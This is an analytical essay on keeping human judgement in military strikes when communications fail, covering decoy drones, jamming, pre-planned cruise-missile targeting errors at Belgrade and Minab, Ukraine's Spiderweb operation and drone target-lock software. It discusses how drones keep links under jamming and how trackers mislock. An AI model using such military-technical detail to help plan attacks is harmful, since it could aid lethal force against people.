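On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland, many of them apparently Gerbera decoys. Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down. A house in the village of Wyryki was badly damaged, and a Polish minister later said that everything pointed to a missile from a Polish aircraft. No one was hurt. It remains disputed whether Russia sent the drones there deliberately.

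Planners may share responsibility for harm from fire that a decoy draws, even though the defenders chose to shoot, because drawing fire is often the decoy's purpose and planners can foresee where the shooting will take place. They can limit the risk before launch by planning a route that avoids towns. Because a decoy reacts to little or nothing on the way, a live operator would add less than a careful plan does, as long as the decoy's navigation works. If it drifts off course, it may draw fire over a town that its planners meant to avoid.

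During a crisis, jamming can also cause escalation, because a government that suddenly loses its early-warning radar may fear that an attack has begun. The radar will recover when the jamming stops, but by then the government may have put its forces on alert or fired.

### The same signal, a different response

Suppose an aircraft without a link picks up a radar signal and its software matches the signal to an entry in its library. The match could start a jammer or launch a missile that homes on the radar. The receiver, the library and the chance of a wrong match are the same in both cases, so the expected harm differs only because a wrong missile launch does more harm than wrong jamming. If one match in a hundred is wrong, a hundred jamming responses would on average blind one wrong radar for a while, whereas a hundred missiles would on average destroy one and perhaps kill its crew.

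The need for oversight depends on both the probability of a recognition error, *p*, and the harm the error would cause, *H*. Better software reduces *p* but not *H*. Jamming usually has a small *H*, which is a good reason to let it continue without a link. But *H* may be large if the system mistakenly jams a radar that is guiding airliners through bad weather. A rule that sorts weapons by the kind of force they use does not distinguish these cases.

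Directive 3000.09 treats jammers and missiles differently. An exempt jamming aircraft would lose its exemption if its software were allowed to launch a missile at each radar it recognised without a person's approval. The aircraft would then need senior approval before development and again before fielding, even if its radar-recognition software had not changed.

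## Pre-programmed strikes: the target is chosen before launch

In a pre-programmed strike, people identify the target before launch, whereas an aircraft that fires at every radar its software recognises has to identify its targets in flight. The pre-programmed weapon only has to reach the right place, so it can fly without a communications link, but people have to finish all their checks before it leaves.

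Armed forces call the planning behind such strikes deliberate targeting. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) uses that term for planned targets and "dynamic targeting" for targets of opportunity. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a target is deliberate if staff find it early enough to include it in a plan or in the regular orders for air missions. The Air Force warns against equating deliberate targets with fixed ones, because planners can schedule an attack on a ship and can also discover a bunker too late for the normal process. But movement matters a great deal for a weapon without a communications link, because the weapon will go to the target's last observed position.

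### From nomination to launch

Before American planners can destroy an ammunition bunker with a cruise missile, someone has to nominate it as a target and give a reason. Under Air Force doctrine, no target matters merely because it exists, so the nominator has to explain what the enemy does with the ammunition and why stopping that would help the commander.

Analysts then have to establish where the bunker is and what it is. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which people or sensors can detect, from its functional characteristics, or what it does for the enemy. Analysts usually can't observe the function directly. A satellite photograph may show a concrete roof, earth banks and a road, but analysts need other evidence, such as trucks arriving from a munitions factory, to conclude that the bunker holds ammunition.

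Staff also check the site against a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) describes how to compile and verify this list and change a site's status on it. The list protects a school only if someone has added the school to it with the correct location.

Staff then estimate civilian harm by working out how far the warhead's effects could reach, which buildings lie within that distance and how many people are likely to be in them at the planned time. If the estimate is too high, they can choose a smaller warhead or another hour and estimate again. The result depends on assumptions about people's daily routines. For example, planners might accept a strike at three in the morning because the workshop next to the bunker is empty then. If the launch slips by six hours, people will be at work there and the estimate will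 be wrong.

Military lawyers advise on whether the bunker is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In its reservations to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the United States noted that its own doctrine requires intelligence staff, operations staff and a legal adviser to review targets. NATO's doctrine also presumes, when in doubt, that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. The United States rejected this as a legal presumption, but the Pentagon moved closer to NATO's position when it revised its law of war manual in 2023. Such a presumption helps only if a reviewer has doubts, and a reviewer may not doubt a file that lists a building as military.

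The commander then approves the target, usually as one entry on a list. According to the American reservations, staff in the air operations centre typically draft a prioritised list, the joint force commander approves it, and the centre turns it into a plan of attack. A commander with hundreds of entries to approve can't examine each photograph, so relies on the staff's earlier checks.

A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff places the commander's decision in the fourth of six phases and mission planning in the fifth, so time passes after approval while planners work out the route. Planning was slow for early cruise missiles because planners had to find terrain that the missile could compare with its stored maps. The journalist Rick Atkinson writes in *Crusade*, his history of the 1991 Gulf War, that much of Iraq was too flat for this, so American planners sent some Tomahawks over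 the mountains of Iran.

### What the weapon does alone

People make every decision about the target before the missile is launched. It then flies the route, corrects its position, dives at the coordinates and detonates. At about 800 kilometres an hour, a flight of 1,000 kilometres takes an hour and a quarter.

Some cruise missiles also check the target as they approach it. Storm Shadow, a British and French missile, compares an infrared picture of the target with a stored one, and if it finds no match it can fly on to a crash site that planners chose in advance. This guards against navigation errors, but it can't detect a mistake about what the building is used for, because the missile compares only physical characteristics. If the planners stored a picture of the wrong building, the missile would find a match and continue its attack.

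Many of these strikes now use long-range one-way drones, which explode on impact. According to The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025), drones account for 95 to 97% of the weapons in Russia's air raids on Ukraine, and missiles for the rest. People make the same decisions when they send a drone to fixed coordinates as when they launch a cruise missile. The drone usually carries a much smaller warhead, so one mistake tends to do less damage. But drones are cheap, so an attacker can launch many more of them, and staff then have more targets to check. Drones are also slow. A propeller-driven drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes about five and a half hours to cover 1,000 kilometres.

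Fire Point's chief executive, Irina Terekh, told UNN that the company's system can recognise a target and make the final approach after a long loss of communication, but that a human still has to be in the loop for now. Another expert in the article worried that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could make a drone a danger to civilians or its own side. Such an error could lead to a wrong strike even if the target was chosen correctly, and only someone with a working link could stop it.

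### How an approval ages

A commander's approval of a strike depends on where the target is, what it is used for and who is nearby. Each of these can change after the approval, at very different speeds.

Suppose a commander approves strikes on a bunker and a mobile launcher at noon, and the weapons arrive at 12:30. The bunker is at the same coordinates, but the launcher may have moved, as it may have after a delayed surveillance report. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its original position, a circle of about 1,257 square kilometres. If it were equally likely to be anywhere in that circle, the chance of finding it within 100 metres of a given point would be one in 40,000.

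That is the worst case for a half-hour flight, and the crew may not have moved at all. But over the five and a half hours the slow drone takes, the radius grows to about 220 kilometres, and the circle covers an area larger than England. To hit the launcher, an attacker needs either a weapon that arrives within minutes or one that can search for it.

A building's use can change, but usually slowly, so the flight time adds little risk and the age of the information adds much more. Suppose, for illustration, that buildings of a certain kind change use on average once in 20 years, with the same chance in every year. The probability that one has changed after *t* years is then 1 − *e*^(−*t*/20). This is about three in a million over a half-hour flight, but 39% if analysts last checked ten years before the strike. Any plausible figure in place of 20 years gives a similar contrast.

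The law of war requires an attacker to cancel a strike once it becomes clear that the target is not military, and a communications link makes that possible after launch. But very little is likely to change at a fixed building during the flight, so a link would help mainly if it carried a picture in which somebody noticed an old mistake, as the F-15E crew did with the church in Serbia. Without such a picture, a new photograph taken the day before the strike would help more than the ability to abort.

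The number of people near a target changes much faster than a building's use. A school may be empty at dawn and full two hours later, so an estimate of civilian harm can be out of date within a morning even when everything else in the target file is correct.

### Operation Spiderweb

Parked aircraft fall between the bunker and the launcher, since they can take off at any time. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers on the ground with small drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks near the air bases. The Security Service of Ukraine ran the operation and called it Spiderweb.

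UNN's *Head of the SSU revealed some details of the "Spiderweb" special operation* reports what Vasyl Maliuk, the agency's head, told journalists about the choice of targets. The operators entered the control centre at five in the morning and gave up their phones. Each had a specific aircraft as a target and a terrain model that showed the route. Maliuk put the number of drones at 117. Preparations had taken a year and a half, but if Maliuk meant that the operators received their targets that morning, the final choice was made only hours before the strike.

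The Security Service of Ukraine stated in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that some drones lost their signal and switched to a planned route using artificial intelligence. It added that the warhead activated automatically "upon approaching and making contact with a specific target". The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, summarising a Business Insider article, reported instead that the warheads activated when the drones detected targets.

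A warhead that explodes on contact works like an ordinary artillery shell, and people have chosen its target by choosing the route. If detection triggers the warhead, software has to judge whether the object in front of the camera is a target. The agency's text supports the contact reading, as does the translation in Janes, which refers to "contacting a specifically designated target". Janes thought operators probably took manual control near the aircraft.

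In CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar concludes that the operation combined remote control with some autonomy. She thinks image-recognition software probably helped the operators aim, but found no public confirmation that any drone struck autonomously. Ukraine has not published how many drones lost their signal, or whether any of those hit an aircraft.

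Estimates of the damage also differ. Reuters's *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reports the American officials' estimate, and Meduza's *Ukraine's 'Spiderweb' operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025) quotes a senior NATO official. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) relies on foreign officials and published analyses of images. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* collects counts by several groups that studied satellite pictures and the drones' own video.

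| Source | Aircraft hit or damaged | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | 41 | most of the 41 |
| American officials, in Reuters | up to 20 | around 10 |
| NATO official, in Meduza | 40 | at least 10 to 13 |
| Liang | no separate figure | 12, of which 11 were bombers |
| Analysts in The Insider | 22 or 23, from video | 12 to 15, including some badly damaged, mostly from satellite images |

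The figures for destroyed aircraft, apart from Ukraine's, agree fairly well and suggest roughly one aircraft destroyed for every eight to twelve drones. Liang found that all the confirmed losses were at two of the four bases, Belaya and Olenya. At the other two, video showed drones striking aircraft, but satellite pictures showed no significant damage. Analysts in The Insider suggested that the warheads of those drones may not have exploded, or that the damage was too small to see from space. None of these figures shows how well a drone performs without its communications link, because nobody outside Ukraine's security service can separate the drones that lost contact from those that people flew all the way to the target.

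Information about a parked aircraft can go out of date within days. Between 2 and 4 June, an undamaged Tu-95 bomber seemed to take the place of a burned one at Belaya. Analysts could not tell whether the Russians had cleaned and repaired the burned bomber or parked another there. A drone sent to that spot could therefore have hit a different bomber from the one its planners had picked. That would hardly have mattered at a bomber base, where the replacement was also a military target, but it could matter a great deal at an airport that handles both military and civilian flights.

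### When people choose the wrong building

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 other people. The bombs hit the coordinates the crew had been given, but the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away.

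George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the mistake to Congress that July. His agency had nominated the target itself, which it did not normally do. An officer had the correct street address of the arms agency but estimated its position from the house numbers on nearby streets, a method that gives only an approximate location. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases that reviewers used to find protected sites did not have its new location, so the reviewers found nothing wrong. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the location before the attack, but no one stopped the mission. The Chinese government has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

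The B-2 carried a crew, so the strike didn't depend on a link to a distant operator. But the crew released the bombs at night from high altitude, using coordinates that others had supplied. They had no close view of the building, so they could not do what the F-15E crew had done three weeks earlier.

A strike on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air attack on Iran, went wrong in a similar way and killed many more people. Two Tomahawks hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account of the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. By late September, the Pentagon had not released its report and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

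The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating it from the base, and a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main military database used for targeting. People briefed on the early findings told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command, which ran the attack, produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Sources for The Washington Post (2026) also thought an intelligence error was the probable cause.

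The site then went through the same kind of review as the imaginary bunker. Central Command loaded it, still classified as a Guard facility, into Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir. Using Maven, staff did much of the work on target lists in minutes instead of hours. Officials said the order for an overwhelming first attack had also shortened the time for final checks. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that pace, even if only 1% of the files were wrong, about ten strikes a day would go to the wrong place.

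Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm might have caught the mistake, but nobody from it reviewed the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for this work, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. These reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and officials said it was unclear whether one would have raised questions about the site.

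Accounts of the software's part in the error conflict. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it's unclear why. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence of a fault in its software. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said the Pentagon's target-development platform did produce warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they concern different software or staff. The remedies differ, because better software would address a missing warning but not an ignored one, which calls for somebody with the time and authority to hold back a target.

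Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, United Nations investigators found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

In both Belgrade and Minab, people selected the target and several others reviewed it. A pre-programmed strike therefore still has human oversight, but it takes place before launch. Several reviews are worth little more than one if they all rely on the same database. Three reviewers who each had an independent one-in-ten chance of missing an error would all miss it once in a thousand times, but if they all look up the same wrong entry, they may all miss it every time.

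A working communications link would probably not have saved the school on its own. Even if controllers could still have redirected the missiles, nothing in the officials' account suggests that anyone following the attack knew the target was a school. Some Pentagon staff worked out within hours that the United States was responsible, but by then it was too late to abort the strike.

Palantir has since added software to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the software had already caught some anomalies. It can run before launch, while an analyst still has time to order a new photograph. But it would still miss a note like the one from 2019 unless somebody connects it to the systems where analysts record what they notice.

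## Keeping a human choice of target under jamming

A drone pilot hunting for supply trucks can't pick a target before launch, because nobody knows yet where the trucks will be. The pilot has to choose during the flight, over a link that the enemy is trying to jam. A person can still make that choice if operators use a link that carries very little data, or if they mark the target while the link works and let software fly the last stretch.

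### What fits through a weak link

Sending data more slowly makes a link harder to jam. A receiver has to gather enough energy from each bit to tell it apart from the noise. If a transmitter sends a tenth as many bits per second at the same power, each bit carries ten times as much energy, and the enemy needs about ten times as much jamming power to block it. High-definition video takes several million bits per second, so an aircraft that sends small still pictures instead could withstand roughly a hundred times as much jamming.

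Scharre's 2015 article in War on the Rocks relies on this saving. He reproduced a 12-kilobyte frame from video of an F-15 strike in Iraq. He estimated that a connection as slow as a 56K modem, the telephone modem of the 1990s, could send two such frames a second with capacity left for commands.

That estimate is wrong. Engineers measure modem speeds in kilobits and file sizes in kilobytes, and a byte is eight bits. A 12-kilobyte frame is therefore 96 kilobits, and a link that carries 56 kilobits a second needs about 1.7 seconds to send it. Two frames a second would require 192 kilobits a second, more than three times what the modem can carry. Scharre may have confused the two units, since a link that carried 56 kilobytes a second could easily send two frames a second.

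| Speed of the link (kilobits per second) | Time to send one 12-kilobyte picture | Distance a vehicle at 60 km/h covers in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.5 seconds | 8 metres |
| 56 | 1.7 seconds | 29 metres |
| 9.6 | 10 seconds | 167 metres |
| 2.4 | 40 seconds | 667 metres |

The mistake has little effect on Scharre's main argument. Someone who must approve an attack on a parked missile launcher needs one good picture and can wait two seconds for it, or even 40. The aircraft can send the picture in a short burst, which also gives the enemy less time to detect the transmission.

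The correction matters more for his claim that half-second updates would let operators respond to events on the ground. In the 1999 church incident, the F-15E crew had about nine seconds from when the picture cleared to when the officer steered the weapon away. Scharre's 15-kilobyte picture of a church would take 2.1 seconds to send over the modem link, so about four pictures would have arrived. That might have been enough to recognise the church, but steering by four pictures would have been much harder than steering by video. Newer compression methods can roughly halve the size of a picture, but the modem would still send only about one frame a second.

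Scharre judged that a trained operator could use the grainy frame to tell a tank or mobile launcher from a bus or truck, but acknowledged that it was too coarse for finding and tracking people. If such a picture is 320 pixels wide and covers 100 metres of ground, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres. A seven-metre tank is then about 22 pixels long, but a person seen from above is only one or two pixels wide. If the camera zooms in until the picture covers 20 metres, the person is about eight pixels wide, but the operator can no longer see anyone 30 metres from that person. Getting both views takes two pictures and twice the time.

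Scharre thought this limitation mattered little. He believed the United States looked for individual people mainly in counterinsurgency wars, where it was unlikely to have trouble with communications, and would mostly attack military equipment where an enemy could jam. But *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (Pavlov and Hunder, Reuters, 2025) describes jammers as ubiquitous on the front line in Ukraine, where drones attack soldiers on foot as well as vehicles. Even when the target is a vehicle, the operator needs to know who is beside it. A still picture may show three figures next to a truck without showing whether they are unloading shells or walking past.

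### Relays, nearby controllers and fibre

Relay aircraft can carry a radio link over hills and beyond the horizon. Over flat ground, an operator's antenna ten metres high loses line of sight to a drone flying at 100 metres once the drone is about 47 kilometres away. A relay aircraft at 3,000 metres has line of sight to the same drone out to about 231 kilometres. Scharre considered unmanned aircraft ideal relays because they can stay up for days, and he expected them to form chains back to a controller when no crewed aircraft was nearby.

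CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, reports that Ukrainian soldiers turn ordinary small drones into relays by adding radio equipment, but that relays are not always available or reliable. Each relay is also another aircraft the enemy can jam or shoot down, and longer chains of relays are less reliable. If each of four connections in a chain works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only 81% of the time.

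A controller in a crewed aircraft nearby needs fewer relays. Scharre gives the example of SoSITE, a DARPA project in which small, expendable aircraft would find and track targets and send snapshots to a pilot for final approval. The delay would be short because the signal would not have to travel round the world through satellites and ground stations. But the pilot would have to fly fairly close to enemy defences, and removing that danger is one of the main reasons for using unmanned aircraft. The pilot would also have limited attention. If 20 aircraft each sent one picture a minute, the pilot would have to judge one every three seconds while flying.

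Better radios can keep a direct link working for longer. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine a reconnaissance drone, the X2, that transmitted on fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming cut it off. Skydio's next model resists jamming better. According to CSIS, the American V-BAT drone that found Russian Buk launchers in 2024 relied at the time on stronger transmitters and rapid switching between frequencies. It relayed the launchers' coordinates for the HIMARS strike, so its link survived the jamming well enough for people to make the decision to attack.

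Satellites still connect some strike drones in Ukraine to their pilots despite heavy jamming. The Hornet, an American-designed drone, carries a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. But according to UNIAN's summary of a Business Insider report, steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes make the antenna lose the satellite, so the picture can disappear during the final approach.

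Starlink drones also need permission to use the network. In August 2026 the Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, cited a Financial Times report that Ukraine was seeking approval to use the drones against missile launchers up to 200 kilometres inside Russia. A drone that flew beyond the approved area would have no link even if nobody jammed it.

A drone can avoid radio altogether by unwinding a thin optical fibre behind it, which carries live video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) attributes fibre's spread to its being simple, easy to mass-produce and immune to jamming, while software that could follow a target was still unreliable. By mid-2024, Russian fibre-optic drones were causing Ukraine serious problems, and a year later Ukraine was rushing to catch up.

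A fibre-optic cable preserves more of the human role than any of the radio links, because the pilot has full video and can turn the drone away until the last moment. But the spool adds weight, and the cable can snag or break and is too short to reach a target hundreds of kilometres away.

### Marking the target before the link fails

Target lock allows a drone to finish an attack that a pilot has begun. CSIS describes how this works in VGI-9, a Ukrainian system for first-person-view (FPV) drones, small drones that pilots steer using video from an onboard camera. As the pilot flies towards the target area, the display shows how badly jamming is affecting the connection. If the connection is failing, the pilot can switch to a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction so that it flies straight through the jammed zone. The pilot can take over again on the other side. Because the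 pilot has not yet chosen a target when contact is lost at this stage, they can still make that choice after regaining control.

Once a target comes into view, the pilot confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. The software then steers the drone towards the marked target. While the link lasts, the pilot can make small corrections, for instance to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest. If the link fails, the drone completes the approach alone.

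The software does this by finding the marked object again in each camera frame and steering towards it. In the TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm follows the object, another controls the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the object's outline. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* calls this "fire-and-forget" operation, but it begins only after the drone has locked onto a target. By contrast, Russia's V2U lacks the parts an operator would need to control it and selects targets itself, according to Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026).

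The time between the pilot's decision and impact depends on how far the drone was from the target when the pilot marked it. RBC-Ukraine reports that the TFL-1 guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres. A drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour and in nine seconds at 200 kilometres an hour. ZIR, another Ukrainian system, can reportedly operate alone for up to three kilometres, which takes nearly two minutes at the lower speed. Even two minutes is short compared with a cruise missile's flight of an hour or more. This short delay is the main reason to treat a strike with target lock as one that a person chose.

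A drone can be designed to abort its mission when its link fails. According to UNIAN, a person confirms each attack by Blaze, a Latvian interceptor drone, which destroys itself if it loses contact. Self-destruction is a sensible rule for a drone that may fly over the cities it protects, but a strike drone with the same rule would be useless against an enemy with a good jammer.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses "fail-safe" as Scharre does, for a system that can still complete its attack after losing the link. Blaze, which gives up its attack when it loses the link, is not fail-safe in this sense.

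### Use in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

Target lock was still a small part of the drone war in 2024. That year Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with some form of artificial intelligence, compared with nearly two million drones overall. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing such software for almost two years still called it "raw". Stepanenko reports that he found it worked reasonably well on longer-range fixed-wing drones but only moderately well on the small drones used at the front.

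DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, cites a Ukrainian colonel who said that pilots had used the TFL-1 module since March 2025 and that dozens of units now had it. Litnarovych reported for UNITED24 Media that the drone maker Vyriy announced mass production of a model with the module already installed in September 2025. By November Ukraine had introduced dozens of target-lock systems and installed some of them on thousands of drones, according to Pavlov and Hunder. A pilot with the call sign Mex told them that he could not have made a 20-kilometre strike on "what appeared to be a Russian tank" without the software.

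*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) places the turning point for the longer-range drones that followed in the spring of 2026, when they began attacking Russian supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes one of them, the Hornet, as a polystyrene aircraft that costs about $6,000, carries 4.5 kilograms and flies more than 100 kilometres. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, the operator of another Ukrainian drone, the LITAVR, controls only its speed during the final approach.

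In August 2026 Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment and a former drone operator, discussed target lock with Business Insider. UNIAN quotes him as calling it very useful because pilots often lose the signal before impact. He added that every system on the battlefield still has considerable human control. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports from the same interview that the operator identifies and marks the target, and the software follows it for the last few seconds.

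Zhluktenko serves in the army that uses these weapons, so he has an interest in presenting them as under control. But a Russian security source gave the state news agency Tass a partly similar account in September. Janes quotes the source as saying that most Ukrainian drones attacking targets inside Russia follow pre-programmed routes, while some sent against high-value targets remain under active control. Neither source said that Ukraine routinely lets drones choose their own targets.

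### How often the drones hit

Manufacturers advertise large improvements from target lock. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives results from a trial and from combat. A second article by DroneXL (2026) quotes a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, a small drone from the same company as the Hornet.

| Drone or system | Claimed result | Who supplied the figure |
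|---|---|---|
| Small drones flown by hand | 10–15% of missions succeed; 30–50% with highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80%, up from 10–20% | Military and company sources interviewed by CSIS |
| TFL-1 in a trial | 10 hits in 10 launches | The unit that ran the trial |
| TFL-1 in combat | About 50% of the first 20 uses | Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade |
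| TFL-1 in general | Strikes 2 to 4 times as effective | The manufacturer's chief executive |
| Bumblebee | More than 70% direct hits | The manufacturer's sales pamphlet |

None of these figures comes from an independent test. Defence Matters notes that no such data are public for the TFL-1, and the company's claim has varied. Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results* reports an improvement of two to five times. The CSIS study's range of 70 to 80% is based on agreement among its interviewees, some of whom work for companies that sell the software. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% could be anywhere from 3.5 to eight times.

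The two TFL-1 results show how much combat conditions matter, although both samples are tiny. A weapon with a true hit rate of 75% would hit ten times out of ten in about one set of ten shots in 18. Ten hits in 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 27% and 73%. The brigade's result is well above the 10 to 15% that most missions achieve, but no better than the upper end of what skilled pilots manage by hand. It also comes from early use, and the software may have improved since.

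According to DW, the newspaper Die Welt quoted Ukrainian soldiers who said that many HX-2 drones, made by the German company Helsing, crashed or could not fly during tests in 2025 and that the hit rate was low. Helsing disputed the report and called the first results "encouraging".

The figures also measure different things. A drone may reach a tank without disabling it, and CSIS describes the software as good enough to hit a tank or trench but not always a vehicle's weak point. More importantly, a hit rate does not show where the other drones went. If 10 of 20 drones missed, all 10 may have landed in fields, or some may have struck things nobody had marked. Anyone judging whether the drones kept to the human's choice of target would need to know how many misses were of each kind.

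Target lock also makes the drones easier to fly. UAS Vision repeats a claim that new operators can learn the TFL-1 in about ten seconds. Recognising a lawful target takes as much training as before, so an army that shortens pilot training because the software does the steering may produce pilots who are worse at choosing targets.

### When the tracker jumps

Tracking software can shift its lock from the marked object to something else. Stepanenko describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The software generally identifies an object by its appearance and predicted position, so smoke, a shadow or a similar vehicle passing in front can make it lose the target. The manufacturer who called the technology raw also said his drones had trouble following moving targets.

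If the lock moves to another object while the link still works, the pilot may notice and correct it. Without the link, the drone attacks an object that nobody chose. Hitting debris instead of an armoured vehicle wastes a drone, but on a road used by army trucks and civilian vans, the same error could kill people the pilot had deliberately avoided.

Software can guard against this by measuring how closely each new picture matches the marked object. If the match is too poor, the drone can steer towards empty ground or disarm its warhead. With a strict setting, the drone will also abandon some attacks on the right target, for example when smoke hides a tank for a second, so makers who compete on hit rates have a reason to choose a looser one.

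A lock can also start on the wrong object. Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that the software was trained on cars, motorcycles and other objects, and that it would adjust to a car if he placed a point from two or three kilometres away during the approach. Without a zoom lens, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and 1,280 pixels across covers about 2.3 metres per pixel at 2.5 kilometres, so a car is only about two pixels long. The adjustment helps if the car is alone, but if two cars are close together, the pilot may not be able to tell them apart, and the software may select which one to follow.

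Wood and colleagues think the problems with this limited autonomy are mostly about reliability, predictability and the likelihood of mistakes. They question whether developers have trained such systems on enough material. They cite the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software learned from 800,000 images and can capture fixed targets without an operator in an emergency. At 24 frames a second, that many images would make a film only about nine hours long. The comparison is a little unfair, since successive frames of a film are nearly identical and 800,000 well-chosen pictures could show far more variety. But no one can tell from the number of images alone how often the missile will pick the wrong object.

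### When a civilian enters the picture

A drone that tracks its target perfectly can still carry out a strike that the pilot would have stopped. Suppose a pilot marks a military truck on an empty road, the link fails, and a woman on a bicycle rides up to the truck. The drone still hits the truck, which the pilot chose assuming nobody else was there.

The flight time limits how much can change around the target. In the 9 to 18 seconds a drone may need to fly the last 500 metres, a person on foot covers about 13 to 25 metres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 125 to 250. A pilot who can see a clear area around the truck can rule out most pedestrians, but not a car coming round a bend. Over the three kilometres claimed for ZIR, the same car could travel 1.5 kilometres, so the pilot has to judge traffic well outside the camera's view.

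Soldiers accept similar risks with ordinary weapons. An artillery shell can take half a minute or more to land, and nobody can call it back. A drone with target lock may carry less risk than the shell, because its pilot saw the target recently and its warhead is small. But it carries more risk than a drone that crashes when it loses contact. Pilots lose the signal before impact often enough to make the software worth buying. Those attacks used to fail, but with target lock many of them become completed strikes that nobody could stop in the final seconds.

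In this case the pilot still chooses the target and judges, when marking the truck, that the strike is acceptable. But the pilot loses the chance to change that judgement, which the F-15E crew used to spare the church. Pilots who know that the link may fail have to decide when they mark a target whether the strike would still be acceptable if they could not intervene again. That is harder on a busy road than in an empty field, and a pilot attacking a target in a village street may have to wait for a better moment or give up the attack.

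### When a lost target reappears

When a vehicle drives under trees or a bridge, a tracker that loses it can either stop or search for it again. Helsing advertises its HX-2 as able to search for and re-identify targets without a data connection. Re-identification makes the drone harder to escape, but the software has to determine whether the vehicle it finds is the one it was tracking.

The decision is easy after a short gap. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 50 metres in three seconds, and it may have turned round, so it could be anywhere on a 100-metre stretch of road. If the road has five other vehicles per kilometre, that stretch will contain half of one on average. After 30 seconds the stretch is a kilometre long and will contain five on average. Some of them will not look like the target, but the camera may not show the difference between two white vans.

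In a convoy of identical army trucks, this kind of mistake hardly matters, since the pilot would probably have accepted any of them. On a road that civilians also use, the pilot may have chosen one van because soldiers had just climbed into it. The software can match the van's shape and colour, but once it has lost sight of the van, it can't tell whether a similar one is the van the soldiers entered.

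Limiting how long and how far the software may search would keep the attack close to the pilot's choice. A drone that lost its target for more than a few seconds would have to break off, or ask the pilot again if the link had returned. Without such a limit, a pilot who marks one van can in effect permit an attack on any similar van on that stretch of road.

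## Targets of opportunity: what has to be recognised and judged

If an unmanned aircraft finds a missile launcher after its link has failed, no person has seen the launcher, unlike a van that a pilot has marked. Either the software decides whether to attack, or the decision waits until contact returns. Armed forces call such a find a target of opportunity, but they define the term by their own planning timetable, so it doesn't distinguish targets a person has seen from those only the software has detected.

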